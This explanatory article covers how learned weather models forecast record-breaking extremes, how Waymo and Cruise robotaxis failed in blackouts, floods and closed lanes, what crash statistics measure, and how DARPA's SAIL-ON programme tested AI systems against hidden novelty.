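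Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm at about the right time. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still predicted over 40 mm. FuXi, a third learned model, got the timing and location right but predicted a peak below the old maximum of 33 mm.

Two mechanisms could explain the successes. In *extrapolation*, a model predicts the extreme rain from what it learned from weaker rain near Dubai. In *translocation*, it applies what it learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, and the training data included many such cyclones between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain. The humidity and the southerly wind were each within Dubai's previous range, and only their combination, the amount of moisture moving north, was unprecedented there.

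Sun and colleagues found evidence of translocation but not of extrapolation. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment. Retraining GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms would have required too much computation, so they fine-tuned a trained model on altered data and traced which regions of the input influenced its rainfall forecasts. ECMWF's physics model also forecast the storm quite accurately, so the case doesn't show that GraphCast outperforms physics models.

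Another rainfall study comes closer to real extrapolation. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates many possible continuations from the beginning of a storm. Its developers withheld the most severe storms from training, and StormGen still produced storms well inside the excluded range. However, including a severe storm among many possibilities is a weaker achievement than forecasting that a particular storm will become severe.

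### A year of local records

Single storms are hard to generalise from, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every local record set in 2020. For each calendar month and each cell of a fine grid over land, they took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The weather passed these limits 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. One heatwave can account for many of these because it breaks records in neighbouring cells.

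The comparison covered the physics model HRES and three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at nearly every *lead time* (the interval between a forecast and the weather it describes). Its advantage was largest in the first days and shrank after day five. The results for the 2018 test year showed the same pattern.

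The learned models also predicted too few records. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a coarser grid and published the counts for forecasts two days ahead. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 and with ECMWF's *analysis*, its estimate of the weather when an HRES forecast starts.

| Records over land in 2020 | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
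| Found in ERA5 | 7,754 | 1,084 | 2,676 |
| Forecast by GraphCast | 3,888 | 562 | 1,210 |
| Forecast by Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 561 | 1,344 |
| Forecast by FuXi | 4,616 | 694 | 1,096 |
| Found in ECMWF's analysis | 4,102 | 1,214 | 5,096 |
| Forecast by HRES | 5,489 | 1,066 | 4,438 |

GraphCast predicted about half as many heat records as ERA5 contained. HRES predicted a third more than the analysis contained.

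Zhang and colleagues emphasized that the further a temperature went past the old record, the more the learned models underpredicted it. The error grew almost linearly, as if the training maximum were a soft cap. This pattern was much weaker in HRES. They concluded that learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected newer models that forecast probabilities to share it because they train on the same data.

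### Why a good average falls short on record days

The replies began with what the learned models had trained to do. Developers often train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error. If X is the temperature that will occur and c is the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(X − c)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − c)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the weather is, and no forecast can change it. The second term is zero only if c equals E[X], the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose today's conditions leave an equal chance of 36 °C and 44 °C next week. The best forecast by this measure is 40 °C, even though that temperature will not occur. Averaging also smooths out sharp local peaks. HRES instead produces one physically possible future, which may hit an extreme or miss it.

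An average forecast also looks worse when researchers mark it only on days that turned out extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate their scoring method with a forecast whose possible outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, at a place where the record is 40 °C. Assume that this forecast is perfect, so the outcomes over many such days follow exactly that curve. The single best number is 41 °C, and over all days its average error is zero. The following table keeps only the days that passed a given temperature:

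| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature on them | Shortfall of the 41 °C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C (any record) | 84% | 41.3 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 50% | 41.8 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 16% | 42.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Above 43 °C | 2% | 43.4 °C | 2.4 °C |

The forecast has not changed and has no cap, but its shortfall grows almost linearly with the record margin because the selection removes the cooler days that balanced the hot ones. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, at fixed information, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall of an ideal average forecast. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not enough to establish a structural limit.

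The selection effect does not fully explain why HRES did better. In the example, a single run picked at random from the same bell curve would also average 41 °C, so it would fall short by the same average amount on record days, and its individual errors would be larger. HRES must have had some further advantage. Scoring forecasts only on record days favors those that run too hot, and HRES did predict too many heat records when compared with its own analysis.

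Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection effect, so they also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still performed better. The choice of reference data, discussed below, complicates that result too.

A fairer method scores probabilities on all days. An *ensemble* runs a model dozens of times with small variations, and the share of runs above 40 °C gives the probability of a record. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose the true probability of a record is 84 per cent. On days when a record falls, a forecast of 84 per cent scores (0.84 − 1)² = 0.026, while a forecast of 100 per cent scores 0. Over all days, including the 16 per cent without a record, the 84 per cent forecast has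 the better average, 0.134 against 0.16, because the false alarms are counted.

A second score also takes account of how far the temperature passes the record, u:

S = ∫ᵤ^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, x is the observed temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} equals 1 when x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. In the example, the forecast scores about 1.45 if the day reaches 43 °C and 0.60 if it reaches only 38 °C. The 0.60 is a penalty for the probability the forecast assigned to a record that did not occur. This score is the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, called the "record score" below.

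### Learned ensembles on new records

Biegert and colleagues published the first reply in June 2026. They took the single-number forecasts of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES for 2020 and converted each into probabilities with the same statistical procedure, which requires only that a higher forecast never lower the probability of high values. If 40 °C often occurs when a model forecasts 38 °C, the resulting probabilities reflect that. After this conversion, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they tried. The learned forecasts apparently contained good information about extremes, even where the forecast values were too low.

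However, the procedure used the same 2020 data to fit the correction and to test the forecasts, so it measured potential performance. A forecaster would have to fit the correction on earlier years. When Biegert and colleagues did this with Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1 per cent of values. In a follow-up on the records of 2022, where all the models used the same starting data, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead.

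Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, avoided the conversion by comparing ensembles directly. They tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2, both from Google DeepMind, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 24 per cent and GenCast by 21 per cent. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every run in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. For example, every physics run from three and a half days before 19 July 2022 forecast temperatures that were too low for London that day.

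Weather services rarely issue raw model output, so Wessel and colleagues also tested the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on past data, a form of hybrid. The correction closed part of the gap with the learned ensembles. The corrected ensemble missed as few records as they did, but it forecast records about 40 per cent too often and improved the Brier score by only 14 per cent.

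Van Velthoven and colleagues also covered cold and wind, using four learned ensembles: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979–2021, tested the ensembles on 2022, and raised the threshold in steps to test events further beyond the record. The table shows how much the learned ensembles improved on the physics ensemble's score for forecasting records, with ERA5 as the reference. A negative number means the physics ensemble did better.

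| | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the record | 18 to 34% | 2 to 10% |
| Heat, 2 standard deviations past it | 55 to 62% | 26 to 46% |
| Cold, at the record | 34 to 41% | 9 to 17% |
| Cold, 2 standard deviations past it | 20 to 42% | Three better, U-Cast −4% |
| Wind, at the record | Three at 16 to 19%, GenCast-mini −29% | Three better, GenCast-mini worse |
| Wind, 2 standard deviations past it | Three better, GenCast-mini −37% | Only ArchesWeatherGen better |

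The standard deviations measure how much a month's most extreme value varies from year to year at each place. The learned ensembles clearly did better on heat and cold, though their advantage was smaller at ten days. For wind, most of them lost their advantage at long lead times on the records broken by the largest margins.

The 55 to 62 per cent for extreme heat is less impressive than it looks, because only 28 readings in the year went that far past a heat record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. That is a skill, but a different one from foreseeing an unprecedented heatwave. On the 28 readings, WeatherNext 2 did 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble on a score that covers the whole forecast. The cold results are stronger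 evidence of skill at predicting the extremes themselves. On the 203 readings furthest past the cold records, WeatherNext 2 had a mean record score of 0.38 °C, about half the physics ensemble's 0.74 °C.

### When the reference data decide the winner

No one measures the temperature in every grid cell, so each of these studies had to choose a reconstruction to stand for the truth. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of marking the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues marked all four models on the same 2020 records, first against one reference and then against the other. These are the typical errors (root mean square) two days ahead:

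| | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C), against ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C), against the analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold (°C), against ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C), against the analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s), against ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s), against the analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

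For record heat and cold, which kind of model scores better depends on the data used to check the forecasts, even when the forecasts and events are the same. The learned models do best against ERA5, which they trained on, while HRES does best against the analysis, which comes from the same forecasting system.

Zhang and colleagues also scored HRES and two learned models against a common reference, and HRES was the most accurate. That reference was ECMWF's analysis, which favours HRES in this table. But HRES still outperformed GraphCast even though the version tested had received extra training on analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that included the test year.

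Training history matters for the ensembles too. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the analysis, three of the four learned ensembles generally fell behind the physics ensemble for temperatures just above the heat records, though most regained the lead for records broken by wider margins. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which had trained on the analysis. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, both models started their forecasts from ECMWF's analyses, which were also the reference. Wessel and colleagues report that weather station data, which are independent of both reconstructions, confirmed the learned ensembles' lead on heat.

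The replies are more convincing on temperature. Learned models can give useful probabilities of heat and cold beyond the local record, contrary to the expectation that probabilistic models would fail as the earlier models seemed to. The original finding holds up better for wind, where HRES had the smallest errors on observed records whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because a local record is often ordinary weather somewhere else, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed strong tropical cyclones everywhere on the planet from the training data.

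### Cyclone forecasts in practice

Wind is also the weak point in forecasts of tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 storms of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and the rest from 2025. They scored each ensemble on how much probability it gave to where the storm actually went. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, and GenCast beat it on 78 per cent. An older version of GenCast beat it on 68 per cent of the earlier storms.

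The same learned models underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference. Part of the error probably comes from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. The spread of the learned ensembles also did not match their errors. The learned models did reproduce the tendency of wind speed to rise as pressure falls, with a rank correlation of about −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. This correlation is a looser test than the wind balance that FourCastNet failed.

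A cyclone's track is easier for a learned model to predict because large-scale winds steer the storm, and similar winds are common in the training data even when the storm is exceptional. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, a 2025 study of Pangu-Weather, found that the model beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

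Google DeepMind tried to fix the weak winds by changing the training data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), including staff of the US National Hurricane Center, trained WeatherNext Cyclones on global analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms that records their actual wind speeds. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's average track error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics ensemble and 335 km for GenCast. It achieved its 230 km accuracy just over 30 hours further ahead than the physics ensemble could. It also predicted storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised American physics model with a much finer grid. The developers retrained the model for each test year, a form of maintainer repair, using data up to the end of the previous year.

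These averages do not show how the model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, but they matter to forecasters, who usually combine several models. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted average of models' forecasts improved the combined forecast substantially.

Google has published the model's forecasts in real time since June 2025. In 2025, a version also ran operationally in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the basins the National Hurricane Center covers. Alet and colleagues report that its track errors there were again lower than those of ECMWF's physics ensemble.

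## Robotaxis: blackouts, floods and closed lanes

Software that drives a car has to act within seconds, whereas forecasters who distrust one weather model can check another before they issue a warning. In a *robotaxi*, a taxi without a driver, nobody on board can take over. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. It operated in 15 US cities in November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). American manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so Waymo has had to describe several of its cars' failures in public.

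### What is learned and what people wrote

Waymo's system is part learned and part designed, but the company discloses only its outline. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes a large trained model that combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. People also specified some behaviours, such as treating a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and keeping out of the way of buses. People supply detailed maps too, and set the *operating limits*, meaning the roads, areas and weather in which a car may drive. Outsiders usually can't tell how much training and written instructions each contributed to a given decision.

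When a robotaxi can't work out how to proceed, it automatically contacts remote staff, who give advice without taking control (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

Tesla has moved much closer to a fully learned system. Its release notes for version 12 of the Full Self-Driving software describe a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Such an *end-to-end* system turns camera images into steering and braking without hand-written stages in between. If a Waymo car behaves badly at a dark signal, engineers can change the rule, whereas Tesla's engineers would mostly have to add examples of good driving at dark signals and retrain the network. But the network could also learn useful habits from human drivers that nobody had thought to write down.

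It is hard to say which approach copes better with new conditions. After a blackout in San Francisco stranded many Waymo cars, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected. But those cars had a person in the driver's seat, who could make decisions that Waymo's cars had to refer to remote staff.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's engineers had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and this mostly worked. The cars passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

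In some cases, however, a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may cross, and it waits for the reply. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission this account of the day:

- From noon, cars detected dark signals but had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
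- At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and replies slowed down. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. It had begun returning cars at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. Some of these stops had causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops, and people retrieved it after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, about two per car.

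SFCTA reports that at least three of the stationary cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

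Waymo's engineers had written a rule for dark traffic signals, but having hundreds of cars meet them at once was new. A test of one car at one dark intersection would probably have gone well.

### How a human fallback overloads

The average number of remote staff that a fleet keeps busy is

a = n × r × s

where n is the number of cars, r is the number of requests each car sends per hour and s is the time in hours that a person needs to answer one. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and each answer takes 30 seconds. If every car sends one request an hour, a = 800 × 1 × 30/3,600, or about 7 people. If every car sends a request every five minutes because it keeps meeting dark signals, a rises to 80.

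These rates are illustrative, because Waymo has not published the real ones. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They also had to help cars in other cities. When requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them, the backlog grows until the cars send fewer requests or more assistants come on duty.

Cars normally run into difficulties at different times, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. A blackout removes that advantage because every car in the area faces the same problem at once. Delays can also cause more delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He suspected that companies in this industry lack good methods for sorting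 requests when there are too many. He also pointed out that if the blackout had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have reached the staff.

Smith's larger objection is that if a car waits by simply stopping in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, it may be better described as level 3 than level 4 on engineers' 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. A level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without human help, while level 3 implies that a person still has to be available. Waymo's safety page cites an independent audit that found its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices and its cars count as autonomous. But good practice on ordinary days doesn't answer Smith's objection about a blackout.

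Waymo has since set up an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. This should help in another blackout, but an earthquake could combine dark signals with damaged roads and failed phone networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

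### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

A car that clears the lane by itself avoids this kind of jam, but moving can be worse than staying put. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after certain collisions. In January 2024, Cruise published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what went wrong with this manoeuvre, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

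On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision, so it drove forward about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

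Exponent found that a camera had recorded the woman's legs but the software had not kept track of her. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The manoeuvre suited a minor side collision, where leaving a stopped car in the lane creates a new danger. It followed correctly from a false assumption, as did the result of the braking formula with the wrong value for grip.

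Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software that decides what to do after a collision. This maintainer repair came too late to save the company's robotaxi service. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car approached floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the car ended up in a creek.

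The failure is unusual because the system detected the danger but did not respond safely. Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads. It has not said whether the fault lies in a trained component or in hand-written code.

Waymo narrowed the operating limits the same day. It added weather controls and changed its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. These changes were the interim remedy in the recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, while engineers worked on a permanent one.

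A month later, on 20 May, a storm in Atlanta exposed a weakness in the interim remedy. Another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service issued a flash-flood alert. Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. A passenger told the paper that her robotaxi had tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church car park. After a Waymo agent reversed it out, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

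Operating limits protect a car only if a person or another system foresees the new condition in time to keep the car away from it. A burst water main can flood a street when there is no rain. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to such a flood.

Flooding returned to San Francisco in November. On the 18th, several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused the service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Waymo stopped rides again from 4 am on 23 November, this time across the Bay Area and before any flooding, because forecasts predicted severe storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city gave human drivers similar advice, asking them to avoid nonessential travel.

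### Closed lanes, school buses and conflicting priorities

Freeway roadworks are common, and Waymo's engineers must have expected them, so any novelty lay in the particular arrangements of cones, signs and traffic. Yet NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area.

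Waymo gave two possible causes for the May incidents, and both may have contributed. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Fixing the first problem requires better perception. In the second case, the car could have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway, much as the San Antonio car detected the water and continued.

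An earlier recall shows more clearly how changing one part of a system can disrupt another. Waymo's features to keep its cars from obstructing buses caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The system could now classify a car waiting behind or beside a bus with flashing red lights as obstructing the bus. The car would then drive past, although the law required it to wait for the children.

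NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the failure to this combination of an old feature and a new prediction method, but Waymo did not say whether the new method was learned. XCON's engineers, who changed about half their rules every year, had similar trouble when new rules interacted with old ones. Retraining a learned component can cause the same problem without anyone editing a rule, because it may change the information that a written rule depends on.

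In the most recent failure of this kind, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there, but the car's software evidently did not make adequate use of what its sensors had detected a moment earlier. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished updating the software to address this on 6 November 2026.

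### How well the repairs held

All of Waymo's remedies were maintainer repair, through new software, narrower operating limits or both.

| Failure | New software | Narrower operating limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Update to 3,067 cars in November 2025 | None in the recall |
| Waiting at dark signals | Context about blackouts, and alerts for staff | Service suspended on the evening of the blackout |
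| Driving into floodwater | In development when Waymo filed the recall | Weather controls and map changes from 20 April 2026 |
| Entering construction zones | Update to 3,871 cars in June 2026 | Freeway restrictions until 25 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | In development in late November 2026 | No freeway driving |
| Losing sight of a police officer | Update completed on 6 November 2026 | None reported |

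Waymo can fix its cars quickly because it owns them all. It changed the operating limits within hours of the April flood and installed the June software on every affected car in about two weeks. No company could so quickly correct a mistake that thousands of human drivers were making.

The software repairs were less dependable. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it. Waymo meant the June update to recognize construction zones better and give them more weight. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder.

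These incidents show that the June update did not cover enough variations of the problem, just as KataGo's training on ring attacks left it vulnerable to slightly different rings. The update may still have had some effect, but Waymo has not published how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly before or after it.

From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed the two recalls for closed lanes and manual traffic control. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

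Banning Waymo's cars from freeways reliably keeps them out of closed freeway lanes, but it also limits the service they can provide. Before the cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

### What the crash statistics measure

Waymo's safety record looks very different in its crash statistics. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on its safety page.

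| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. If such crashes occur independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average over this distance is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. The true reduction could therefore be from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

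Waymo bases its counts on crash reports that the law requires, publishes the data for others to check and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. But Waymo chose the methods, and several of its choices are open to criticism:

- *Unreported crashes.* Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 700 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo made no such correction for serious injuries.
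- *The human drivers.* The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says that it lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober drivers only. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, partly addresses the objection about old cars. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of vehicles from 2018 to 2021.
- *Weather and time of day.* The comparison adjusts for location but uses annual mileage figures for human drivers, so it can't match the hours or the weather in which Waymo operates. When Waymo stops service for a flood, its cars avoid those miles while some people still drive them.
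- *Deaths.* Americans die on the road at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, one would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few to measure anything but a very large difference. Waymo also considers its mileage insufficient for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

None of these criticisms comes close to explaining the whole reduction. Waymo's cars are very probably involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers are on the city streets where they operate. The figures combine every software release to date, so we can't use them to judge whether a particular release is equally safe. Individual crashes also still need investigation. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are examining one from January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

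The low crash rate is compatible with the failures in blackouts, floods and closed lanes. The comparison excludes freeways, so the construction-zone incidents could not have changed it even if they had ended in crashes. The statistics also count only crashes, so a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes adds nothing to the total, even though the delay may contribute to a death.

Rare conditions also carry little weight in an average over all miles. Suppose that novel conditions make up one mile in 10,000, that a robotaxi crashes 100 times as often as a human driver in them, and that it crashes 95 per cent less often everywhere else. If the human rate is 1 in both conditions, the robotaxi's overall rate is

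0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 100 = 0.06

It would still have 94 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers. The numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may do far better than this in novel conditions, but if they did this badly, nobody could tell from the overall crash rate.

An average per mile also doesn't show how failures cluster. Human drivers make mistakes for many reasons and at different times, but Waymo's cars run much the same software and rely on the same remote staff, so a condition that one car can't handle can make hundreds fail on the same evening. The crash rate is the more useful figure for a passenger choosing a ride on an ordinary day. A fire department also needs to know how many cars could stop at once in the next blackout and how long moving them would take.

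## DARPA's tests with novelty hidden from the builders

Waymo discovered most of the gaps in its software on public roads. Finding such gaps beforehand requires testing under conditions the engineers did not expect, so someone else has to write the test. DARPA studied this problem from 2019 to 2023 in a research programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty).

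*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019), written as SAIL-ON began, describes machines that meet situations where their knowledge, whether hand-written or learned, is incomplete or wrong. Its example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region with unfamiliar kelp, distorted sonar echoes and strong currents. The vehicle can't practise there millions of times, as a game program can. It has to detect the change, work out which part of its knowledge is at fault and repair that part from limited experience. SAIL-ON therefore asked for systems that could adapt without their maintainers repairing them.

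### A firewall between builders and testers

Holder and colleagues, who include DARPA's Ted Senator, report that in earlier research the same people often built both an agent (a program that perceives and acts) and its test. Even if nobody cheats, these builders can anticipate the novelty in the test. For example, a builder who knows that the floor will become slippery may choose a design that tolerates slipping. The comparisons of walking robots had a similar weakness, because the makers of each winning controller had prepared it for the terrain.

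DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to write tests, and used a firewall to hide the planned changes from the builders. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so its builders could not tune it to a single game. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, the shooting game ViZDoom, and CartPole, in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. Others involved recognising images or activities. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and a separate military one.

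In each trial, an agent first plays a series of ordinary games. Then something in the game changes without warning and stays changed. The testers record how well the agent plays throughout and when it reports a change. They give the same games to a *baseline*, a strong program with no means of handling novelty. The agent returns to its original state before the next trial, so it cannot carry over what it learned. AlphaZero's developers, by contrast, entered each new chess rule themselves and retrained the program.

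The programme sorted changes into a *novelty hierarchy*, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Others who act | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How those others behave | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
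| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player one |
| Environment | Conditions that apply to everything | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What others are trying to achieve | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | Changes that no one's action directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

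These types describe what changed, not how much trouble it causes. Most chess programs would play just as well against a slower opponent, but swapping the rooks and bishops would make their stored openings useless.

### When a change is novel and when it matters

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, gave the programme's central term a mathematical definition. Let E be the record of every state of the world that an agent has experienced, and let D measure how much two states differ in ways relevant to the task. A new state w′ is a *world novelty* if even the most similar state in the record differs from it by more than a threshold δ:

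min D(w, w′) > δ, over all w in E

An *observation novelty* meets the same kind of condition, but the measure compares only the data the sensors deliver. Either kind of novelty can occur without the other. In the braking example, rain changed the road but not the speed readings. A transmission fault can make a familiar scene look new.

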